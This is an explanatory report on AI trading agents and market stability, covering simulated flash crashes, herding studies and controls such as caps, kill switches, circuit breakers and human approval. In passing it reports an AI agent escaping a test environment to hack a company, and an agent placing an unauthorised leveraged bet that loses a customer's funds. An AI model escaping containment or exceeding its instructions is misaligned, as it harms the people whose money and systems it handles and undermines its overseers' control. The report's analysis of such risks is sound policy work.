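To see what that would do to a price, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one asset worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, with the probabilities measured in the first experiment. "Value traders" bought whenever the price fell below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for every dollar of discount. The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. The table shows how often it caused a fall of at least 5%, which the study counts as a flash crash, once DeepSeek agents were in the market:

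| Number of agents | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models they followed, and fell by about 9.6% on average. The price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners ended up with 5.2% less than if they had held their shares. Someone who sold the stock short before posting the headline would have made a profit without hacking any of the agents.

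### Why speed matters so much

The 400 agents held 120,000 shares between them. In another test, an ordinary seller with no agents present sold exactly that many over ten minutes, and the price fell by only 2.6%. The difference is mostly one of speed. If value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of discount, the price has to fall by about

(shares sold per second) ÷ 80 dollars

before they buy as fast as others sell. The ordinary seller sold 200 shares a second, which requires a discount of $2.50. The agents sold 500 a second, which requires $6.25. The rest of the fall seems to come from two details of the simulation, since each agent sold its whole position in one order and the price impact of a sale rose as the price became more volatile. When Wang and Saxena removed either of these, 200 agents no longer caused a crash.

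The same arithmetic explains why faster agents deepened the crash in a third test, which a large seller started. The seller alone pushed the price down by 9.2%, about as much as in the flash crash of 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3%, because many of them sold once they were losing money. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four, it fell by 35.9%. Selling 120,000 shares in one minute means selling 2,000 a second, and the value traders need an extra discount of $25 to buy at that rate.

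The headline crash was a common shock, while the deepened crash came from a feedback loop. Luna's agents ignored prices entirely, so they could cause a crash by all reading the same headline, but they never made an existing fall worse. DeepSeek's agents formed a feedback loop because they reacted to the falling price itself. Gemini's agents came in between, and 400 of them deepened the outside crash only from 9.2% to 10.8%. How AI traders behave in a falling market can therefore depend on the model.

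The weakest part of the simulation is its buyers, whose demand stays fixed however fast the agents become. On a real exchange, a share that drops 9% for no good reason would attract firms that trade in milliseconds, and some AI agents might buy too. With twice as many value traders in the simulation, 200 agents never crashed the market in response to the headline, although 400 still always did. On the other hand, the simulated buyers know the asset is worth $100 and never lose their nerve, whereas some real buyers did in May 2010.

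The agents also act on an unusually regular schedule. Varying their timing or personalities raises the number of agents needed for a crash but doesn't remove the danger. When Wang and Saxena let each agent work on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. Giving the agents five different investor personalities made 200 DeepSeek agents nearly harmless, but not 400.

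Comparing the number of simulated agents with the number of real ones makes the danger look closer than it is, because the simulated agents hold far more money. Each holds $30,000 of one stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood held around $1,700 in total. Wang and Saxena calculate that 1,500 agents would be enough in a market five times as deep. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but the 1,500 agents would need $45 million in a single company, or 18% of the money in all of Robinhood's agentic accounts. Even the original 400 agents hold as much as 7,000 average accounts.

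The simulation also uses only nine model answers for each combination of price change, headline and profit or loss. The small sample matters little for reactions to the headline, since DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, but it matters more for reactions to price. When Wang and Saxena redrew the nine answers at random, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned ordinary selling into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%. For 800 Gemini agents, the range was 0% to 100%. The finding that DeepSeek agents deepen an existing crash is more stable, with a range of 15.8% to 18.1% for 400 agents.

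The agents are deliberately simple and lack the analysts and risk managers that many designs include. A second prompt imitated such a design by adding summaries from analysts and a risk manager who urged caution, but Luna and DeepSeek still sold in most cases. For one model, the researchers also replaced the measured probabilities with more than 10,000 live decisions, and the market crashed about as often as before.

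### What stopped the simulated crashes

Wang and Saxena then added controls that work without input from the language model. A "freeze" blocked all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. "Hard limits" capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A third control let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

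| | Fake headline | Ordinary selling | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze and hard limits together removed the agents' effect on both price shocks and prevented every headline crash, although the headline still lowered prices by about 1%. Confirmation from a second source worked perfectly against the fake headline but did nothing about falling prices. This check also depends on the second source being independent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs.

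An automatic stop-loss had the opposite effect to a hard limit because it sells the position. With the trigger at 3%, the stop-loss made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their triggers, much as liquidations do in crypto markets. Stopping an agent adds no sale to the market and leaves its owner with a loss that may recover.

The last row supports the claim that existing pauses would miss such a crash. American exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, set 5% either side of its average over the previous five minutes. This rule never paused trading in 300 simulated runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Thinly traded stocks, which the simulation resembles more closely, generally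 have a wider band, so a pause would be even less likely. The rule did help in the outside crash, where it paused trading about twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

The freeze also interrupts trading in calm markets. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because their own trades moved the price enough to trigger it. When Wang and Saxena lowered the asset's true value by 8%, a case where a freeze might be expected to trap owners in a falling stock, agents without controls still did worse for their owners than holding on would have. They pushed the price about 10% below the new value before it recovered.

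### Agents that ignored the crowd

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). Hansen and Lee repeated a laboratory experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four language models.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and each can see the earlier trades. Each also gets a private signal about the asset's value, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. A trader who buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one is using private information. A trader who would make the same trade on either signal is in a "cascade", and is herding if that trade follows the majority.

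In one version of the experiment, the models followed their own signal in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another, the figures were 97% and 51%. Cascades made up between 0% and 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's. When the models ignored their signal, they traded against the crowd.

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But their analysis of the models' explanations shows that the models' independence from other traders was partly a mistake. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the model worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone. One agent saw a price of 15.52 after a run of sales, received a bad signal, and bought because a bad signal still left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100. A trader who also learned from the earlier sales would have valued the asset at about 7 and sold.

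In the version where the models followed their signals 97% of the time, the price adjusted slowly, so copying others, or herding, was the better choice in more than a third of cases. The models never herded, and they earned an average of 3.8 lire, the experiment's currency. When Hansen and Lee changed the prompt to tell the models when herding was the best choice, the models herded in 47% of decisions and earned 15 lire.

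The paper's summary describes this as guiding the models to maximise profit, which makes the effect sound easier to produce than it was. The models herded because their prompt specified when to herd. Telling a model only to act as a professional trader who maximises profits changed little. Still, firms will train their agents to make money, and an agent that learns to read other people's trades would no longer make the mistake that made these models so independent.

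A smaller test from the same paper supports the warning better. Hansen and Lee reversed the usual colors, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. One of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then made the wrong trade every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, whereas a group of confused people would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out.

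### Agents that forecast prices

In Hansen and Lee's experiment, the traders acted one at a time and each bought or sold a single unit, so they could hardly have caused a crash. Two other studies used markets in which the agents' own forecasts set the price.

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, asked six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to predict a price for 50 rounds. In one market, raising the average forecast by one unit raised the price by about 0.95 units, as in a stock market where people buy what they expect to go up. In the other, it lowered the price by the same amount, as when farmers who expect high prices grow too much. The agents quickly found the stable price of 60 in the second market but approached it slowly in the first, as people do. They varied less than human participants, which agrees with the evidence that copies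 act alike.

Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 is current, and later models have turned out to be much more diverse. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 of them in a similar market. (Maxime Saxena, the lead author, is not the Saxena who worked with Wang.) The price each round was

(average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05,

where 3 is the asset's dividend and 5% is the interest rate. The asset is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60, and the agents had enough information to work this out. If everyone simply repeated the last price, any error would shrink by 5% a round. To make a bubble, the agents have to expect a rise to continue.

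Five of the 15 models caused a bubble, and some drove the price to nearly 1,000, the highest forecast allowed. Three newer models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or very near 60. The other seven made biased forecasts without causing a bubble. Bubbles seemed to require middling ability, enough to project a trend but not to calculate what the asset was worth. In the original experiment, five of six groups of people produced a bubble.

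Better models may not make markets calmer when different models trade together. Saxena and colleagues put six models in the same market. Only two of them had produced bubbles on their own, but bubbles formed in about half of the 50 mixed runs. The better models worked out that 60 was a losing forecast while others were driving the price up, so they began to follow the trend.

When GPT-5 Mini traded in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a bubble-forming model, it adapted cautiously and made the bubbles slower to form. In the same position, Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the other traders would predict. It earned about two thirds more than GPT-5 Mini, but the bubbles became shorter and sharper, which was worse for the market.

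Some of the newer models recognised the experiment from their training data, which may have helped them find the right price, though none could state how high the original bubbles went. Saxena and colleagues also studied only one market in which all six models differed, and a different mix might have been stable. Their result shows that a minority of trend-followers can destabilise a market, but not how often that would happen.

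Capable agents might also exploit trend-followers on purpose. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to do this.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "herding", which can mean copying other traders or just making the same trade at the same time. Hansen and Lee's agents did not copy each other, and each had a separate signal, so their errors partly canceled out. Wang and Saxena's agents did not copy each other when they reacted to the headline either, but they all sold because they had all read the same thing. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that this can happen, and say that they left the effect of shared models to other research.

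The studies also differ in what the agents knew about the asset's worth. Wang and Saxena's prompts included prices, a position and perhaps a headline, but no estimate of value, so a falling price was one of the few pieces of information the model had. Ross and colleagues gave the agents in their own simulated market an estimate of value. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90, and the price followed it more closely as they replaced more of the random traders with AI agents. The agents all agreed, which helped because the estimate they were given was roughly right.

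Ross and colleagues then showed every agent eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI agents in the market, the average price error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, down from 100% with neutral comments. The test was harsh because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, and the comments could not affect random traders. But the models and market were the same as in the calmer result, so the false information must have caused the change.

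This comparison is probably the best available answer to whether AI traders amplify shocks. They dampen shocks when each agent has a reasonable estimate of the asset's value, and amplify them when many agents share a false estimate or have only the price to go by. It also explains why a more capable model might be safer on most days and more dangerous on a few, because the skill that lets it respond correctly to good information also makes it respond to bad information the same way other agents do.

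Prompts matter less, though they did change how often the agents sold or herded. Telling agents what kind of trader to be had mixed effects. It did little in Hansen and Lee's experiment, but in Wang and Saxena's, some Luna agents began selling as prices fell once they were told to be momentum traders. The choice of model often had a larger effect than the prompt. Nearly all of these studies used small, cheap or old models, so their rankings of particular models will not stay useful for long.

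### What Project Logos could add

The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found that the evidence on herding is mixed and that no study it reviewed had measured herding among agents in a live market. Economists have long been able to measure whether a group of investors buys and sells the same shares together, but doing this for agents requires records from many firms.

In an April letter to a parliamentary committee, the Bank of England said it would work with foreign counterparts to test AI agents for herding, and denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June the Bank for International Settlements launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project, which is still under way, simulates a market in which language models act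 as portfolio managers.

Logos will compare these managers with others that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions. Wang and Saxena had no such comparison, so they could show that AI agents deepened a crash but not that the agents were worse than the software that firms already use. Logos will also examine how the agents interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. Portfolio managers have choices that an agent trading one stock lacks, such as moving into bonds. That might spread their sales over several markets or carry a shock from one market to the next.

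The answers will depend on how the simulated prices respond to trades and on which models the central banks choose. To apply the answers to a real market, regulators would also need to know which models traders use and how much of each asset their agents hold. Brokers can report the holdings, but they may not know which model is in use when customers bring their own.

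## Limits, halts and delays that contain failures

Limits, halts and delays reduce the damage from faults that tests and audits fail to remove before an agent starts work. Which failures these controls can stop depends largely on where they act. Owners can put them on a single agent, brokers on the orders they pass on, exchanges on a whole market, and developers on a DeFi protocol, the set of smart contracts that provides a service.

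| Where it acts | Brittle logic | Exploits | Feedback loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (spending caps, hard limits, kill switches) | Limits the loss to the cap | Limits the loss, unless the attacker can change the cap | Weak, because many small sales add up |
| Firm (order checks) | Stops orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced | Misses orders that look normal | Limits one firm's contribution |
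| Market (price bands, pauses) | Limits how far an error can move a price | Slows manipulation on that market only | Gives buyers time to return, but may hurry sellers |
| Protocol (pauses, withdrawal limits, time locks) | Stops further losses, but can delay the repair | Misses a theft in one transaction unless the limit is automatic | Cannot stop selling elsewhere |

### Caps and kill switches on the agent

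A cap limits losses even if nobody understands the fault. If software outside the model refuses to send more than $500 a day, an agent with a $50,000 wallet can lose at most $1,500 over a three-day weekend, whether it has misread its balance or acted on false information from someone else. A cap that exists only in the agent's instructions is much weaker, because a stranger may get the model to ignore it. The agent also must not be able to access the software that enforces the cap. This is a realistic worry, since an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

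A dollar cap also depends on the token's quoted price. If a faulty feed quotes a token at a thousandth of its value, an agent with a $500 cap can send tokens worth $500,000. A second cap on the number of tokens would prevent this.

Daily caps don't prevent slow losses. A shop agent that sells everything slightly below cost, for example, may never reach its limit. Separate caps on each agent also do little to limit the combined effect of many agents. If 150,000 customers each let an agent sell $500 of shares a day, the agents can sell $75 million of one small company's shares in a day without any agent exceeding its cap. Reid and colleagues write that interactions between agents can cause failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

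A kill switch can stop only what the agent has not yet done, so it has to act in time. It can even raise the owner's risk if it stops an agent that has bought an asset but not yet hedged it.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, under which Knight Capital paid its penalty, also covers orders that customers send through a broker. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's systems to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. The broker must keep these financial checks under its own direct control and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

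The SEC found that Knight, in its reviews, had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering how its order router might malfunction. Firms still fall short in similar ways. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that set limits too high for their business, exempt some types of order, or rely on a vendor's checks without understanding them. If a broker normally trades $10 million an hour, an hourly limit of $5 billion would not stop most errors in time.

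The European Union's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to:

- block orders with prices outside a set range, or with an unusually large value or volume;
- limit how many messages they send to an exchange;
- disable a trading system automatically after a preset number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on;
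- generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event;
- be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately;
- test their systems every year with twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

The automatic shutdown is the most useful of these against failures at machine speed, because it needs a person only to restart the system. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so the regulation also requires firms to plan how they will manage the positions left behind. Firms must also make sure that a shutdown does not itself disrupt the market.

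In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained how it expects firms to apply these rules. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes a soft block, which warns a trader, from a hard block, which the trader cannot override. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. When a program splits a large order into smaller ones, ESMA also expects the firm to check their running total against the original order, to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. Such a check would have stopped Knight's router. Unlike the regulation, the briefing is not binding.

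ESMA wrote the briefing after reviewing firms' controls in response to a flash crash in Nordic shares in May 2022. The crash showed why the distinction matters. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it and passed the other $189 billion to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order. A pop-up had listed more than 700 warnings, but the trader could see only the first few without scrolling and could dismiss them all at once.

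Order checks miss failures in which every order looks normal. An agent that acts on a fake headline and sells the 300 shares it owns at the market price breaks no limit on size, price or credit. The American rule also applies only to securities, so most bitcoin trading and most of DeFi fall outside it.

### Pauses that cover a whole market

The exchange pause in Wang and Saxena's simulation followed the Limit Up-Limit Down rule, which American exchanges adopted after the 2010 flash crash. The rule sets a band around each share's recent average price, 5% for large companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most others. The band doubles for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. When the lowest offer reaches the bottom of the band, or the highest bid reaches the top, trading in the share stops for five minutes unless traders accept or withdraw that offer or bid within 15 seconds.

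Prices reached the edge of a band in this way 97,195 times in 2025, according to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), but only 10,763 trading pauses followed. In most of the other cases, traders filled or cancelled the order within 15 seconds. That suggests most extreme quotes are brief, although these counts don't measure how many crashes the rule prevented. About 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of the securities the rule covered.

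As in the simulated crashes, a steady fall can stay within the band because the band moves with the price. A share that loses 1% a minute is usually about 2.5% to 3.5% below its recent average, so it never reaches a 5% band, even though it loses a quarter of its value in half an hour.

The rule also applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. New York time, while some agents work around the clock. In August 2026 the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary bands for trading between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m., with an expected start on 6 December. For most shares, the lower limit is 20% below the closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. If a share closes at $50 and its last price at 7:45 p.m. is $47, it can fall as low as $37.60 overnight.

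Trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches an overnight limit, but the share's main exchange can halt trading for the rest of the night. The new bands end at 4:00 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to companies' early announcements. Neither set of bands covers the early morning or early evening, when companies often publish news and few people trade.

#### China's four-day breaker

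A pause can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop, a problem known as the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it, especially if they need cash that day. Each sale brings the halt closer, which gives other traders the same reason to sell.

The standard example is China's market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect on 4 January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. The index reached both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

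Reasonable evidence supports a magnet effect. On 7 January the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within a few minutes after the pause, and China's securities regulator acknowledged the effect when it suspended the breaker. But investors had other reasons to sell that week. The yuan was weakening, manufacturing figures were poor, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese shares fell by more than a fifth in January, and nearly half of that fall came after the suspension. The breaker probably sped up the selling on those two days, but it did not cause the whole decline.

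The narrow gap between the two limits may have been the worst part of the design. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to stop everyone from trading until the next day. The US market-wide breaker pauses trading at falls of 7% and 13%, and closes the market at 20%. Share prices reached the first limit on four days in March 2020 but never reached the second. This is only modest evidence that a wider gap helps, because other differences between the two markets could also explain it.

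### Pauses, withdrawal limits and time locks in DeFi

If nobody can pause a protocol, as was the case with many of Balancer's pools in 2025, a thief can keep taking money. But when one person holds that power, a stolen key or a bribe may be enough to freeze everyone's assets, so many protocols require several people to approve an action.

Requiring more people to approve a pause makes a prompt pause less likely, but it also makes it harder for a thief to trigger one. For a rough calculation, suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 60% chance of responding within ten minutes at night. If any one of them can pause the protocol, the chance of a pause within ten minutes is 99%. If three have to agree, it is 68%. Suppose also that a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any given key. The chance of stealing at least one is almost 10%, but the chance of stealing three is less than one in 10,000.

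These figures support letting one person pause a protocol but requiring three to change its code, because a mistaken pause might delay users by a few hours, while a malicious change could lose them everything. The figures assume that each key is stolen independently, which is optimistic. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 moved from one engineer's computer to the machines of two developers.

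Pausing a lending protocol can also hurt borrowers. If the price of their collateral keeps falling while they cannot repay their loans or add collateral, they may be liquidated as soon as the protocol restarts. Developers can reduce this risk by letting borrowers repay during the pause, or by giving them some time before liquidations resume.

A withdrawal limit slows a theft even before anyone notices it. If a protocol holds $200 million and releases at most $10 million an hour, a thief who could otherwise have emptied it in one atomic transaction needs 20 hours. If defenders stop the theft after two hours, the thief gets about $20 million and the defenders save the other 90%.

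An hourly withdrawal limit also applies to honest users, so in a panic depositors will hurry to withdraw before others use it up, as in a bank run. Liquidators may also be unable to take out collateral, which leaves bad loans open while prices fall. The limit can slow one source of forced selling, but depositors who cannot withdraw their tokens may sell futures on another exchange to protect themselves.

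A time lock would have exposed the takeover of Beanstalk, but a similar delay held up Compound's repair for days. An exemption for emergency repairs could also let attacks through, because no rule in the contract can separate the two. For example, switching to a new price oracle might correct a false price or introduce one.

A safer exemption covers only changes that reduce what the protocol can do, such as pausing new loans or lowering a borrowing limit. Moonwell made such a change in February 2026 when it cut its borrowing limit in an emergency, but the cut could not stop the liquidations. An exemption for pausing liquidations would have helped there, although in a real crash the same pause could leave lenders with unpaid loans.

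### Should a person approve every action?

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that relying on a human for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". For professional trading she is clearly right. Somebody who takes 30 seconds to review an order can review 960 in an eight-hour day, and Knight's faulty router made more trades than that in a second. But a retail customer whose agent proposes three trades a day can easily check them all, so the case for universal approval is much stronger for retail agents. Robinhood makes approval the default for its own agents.

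Human approval helps only if the person would notice the problem. Beanstalk's founders saw the malicious proposal a day early but missed the problem, as did the people who signed the attackers' transactions at the exchange Drift. Someone who has approved 99 sensible trades will probably look less closely at the next one. The person may also be relying on a summary the agent wrote, so if the agent has the wrong figure for its own balance, the summary will repeat the error.

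Requiring approval only above a threshold directs reviewers to the payments that carry most of the money. Suppose an agent makes 190 payments of $20 and 10 payments of $2,000 each day. A person who reviews the ten large payments checks 5% of the payments but 84% of the money. Without approval, the agent can misspend at most the other $3,800, provided it cannot split large payments into small ones. A threshold should therefore apply to the day's total, or to everything sent to one recipient, as well as to each payment. ESMA has the same concern about traders who slice up a blocked order to get it past a limit.

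An owner might also want to approve some transactions whatever their size, such as a first payment to a stranger, any use of borrowed money, or a purchase of a thinly traded token. Waiting for approval could be costly when an action reduces risk, such as repaying a loan before a liquidation. But an exemption for all such actions would also cover selling in a falling market, which reduces risk for one owner but can feed a downward price loop when many agents do it.

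The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has moved towards this approach. Its draft guidance of June 2026 proposed 12 practices for firms that use AI. According to The Asian Banker, the draft responded to the limits of human review by pointing banks towards using AI to monitor AI. An AI supervisor can check far more actions than a person, but it may share the agent's weaknesses, as Anthropic found when the AI boss it gave its AI shopkeeper proved lenient.

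The final guidance, published on 15 October, put more weight on human oversight. It calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval and to oversee riskier uses more closely, Reuters reported. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Dropping that advice seems sensible, because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may expect it to stop and ask when an instruction would have absurd results. The guidance is not binding, however, and each firm chooses its own triggers.

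### Do existing rules already cover AI agents?

The argument that existing rules are enough for AI agents is fairly strong for regulated firms. A check that rejects an order for $444 billion works the same way whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model wrote the order. If a program chose an order's price, size or timing, the EU's rules on algorithmic trading apply even if a person approved the order. ESMA says a firm is fully responsible for the algorithms it buys. It also recommends testing an algorithm again after retraining as good practice, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested change. New rules written for today's agents might be out of date before they took effect.

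The argument is weaker for the tests than for the order checks. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which is hard with a language model whose output varies from run to run. If the supplier updates the model, the firm's earlier tests may no longer apply. Existing rules also apply mainly to firms individually, so every firm can stay within its limits while their agents all sell on the same false report.

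Breeden said that current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described this as a potential change of course after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough. According to Insurance Journal, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said in April that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system. If that is still true, regulators have some time to fix the gaps before much depends on agents.

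Breeden also asked, as a question for research, whether markets need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a design. A switch that stopped all trading would be simple, but it would in effect be a circuit breaker, with the same drawbacks. One that stopped only the faulty agents would do less damage, but regulators would have to know which orders came from those agents. EU firms must already be able to identify the algorithm behind each order, but that is harder for a broker whose customers bring their own agents.

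Stopping every AI agent could also remove buyers when sellers most need them. In the worst case, the faulty agents have already sold and the switch stops only those that would have bought. A switch that blocked only new sales would avoid this, but it would also stop owners who had good reasons to sell. The trigger would need protection as well, because someone who could set it off with a fake headline could profit from the disruption.

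Regulators could also act through the companies that supply the models. If a faulty update affected thousands of agents, its supplier might be able to withdraw it faster than regulators could contact every user. Britain has a regime for overseeing suppliers that are critical to the financial system, but by April 2026 the government had not placed any major AI or cloud company under it. A parliamentary committee criticised the delay, and a minister said she expected the first decisions that year.

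### Who pays when an agent loses a customer's money?

Limits still leave some losses, and somebody has to bear them. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent instead makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money and loses everything. Lichtenberg writes that nobody currently has to pay the customer back.

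Who bears the loss depends on whose agent it was and what went wrong. If the broker supplied the agent, the customer could argue that the broker made a trade nobody had ordered. If the customer connected an outside agent, the broker can reply that it received a valid instruction through an account the customer had opened for that purpose. The customer would then have to pursue the agent's developer, whose terms of service may exclude such losses. In practice, a retail customer who connects an outside agent will probably bear most losses.

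The trading rules do little to protect customers from such losses. Under the EU's rules, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must answer to regulators for how those clients trade, but this does not oblige it to repay a client for a bad trade. The American market access rule limits how much a customer can put at risk through a broker, but a customer can lose $1,700 of their own money without coming near a credit limit.

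Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability for mistaken or fraudulent transactions among the biggest issues for agents that shop. When she spoke in June, Britain's finance ministry was planning to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies proposed the Agentic Risk Standard in April 2026 to settle in advance who pays when an agent fails. For a task such as writing a report, an independent account would hold the agent's fee until somebody verified the work. For a task that gives an agent access to a customer's money, the provider would post collateral first. An insurer could also charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer if the agent failed.

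The proposal could encourage providers to prevent the three failures, since their own money would be at risk, but it does not itself stop any of them. It should work best when an agent plainly exceeds its instructions, as in the currency example. It is harder to apply if a customer says "invest this sensibly" and the agent buys a share that falls by half, because the loss alone does not prove that the agent failed. Full collateral would also be expensive. To cover the agentic accounts at Robinhood, providers would have had to set aside about $250 million, the amount those accounts held in October.

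Insurance is cheaper if failures are independent. Suppose 100,000 customers each have $1,700 in an account, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of losing it all to an agent's mistake. The insurer can expect about 500 claims a year, totaling $850,000, which a premium of $8.50 per customer would cover on average. But if all the agents run on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 199 years out of 200 and $170 million in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs 200 times as much money for the bad year. The researchers acknowledge that the main difficulty will be pricing these risks accurately.
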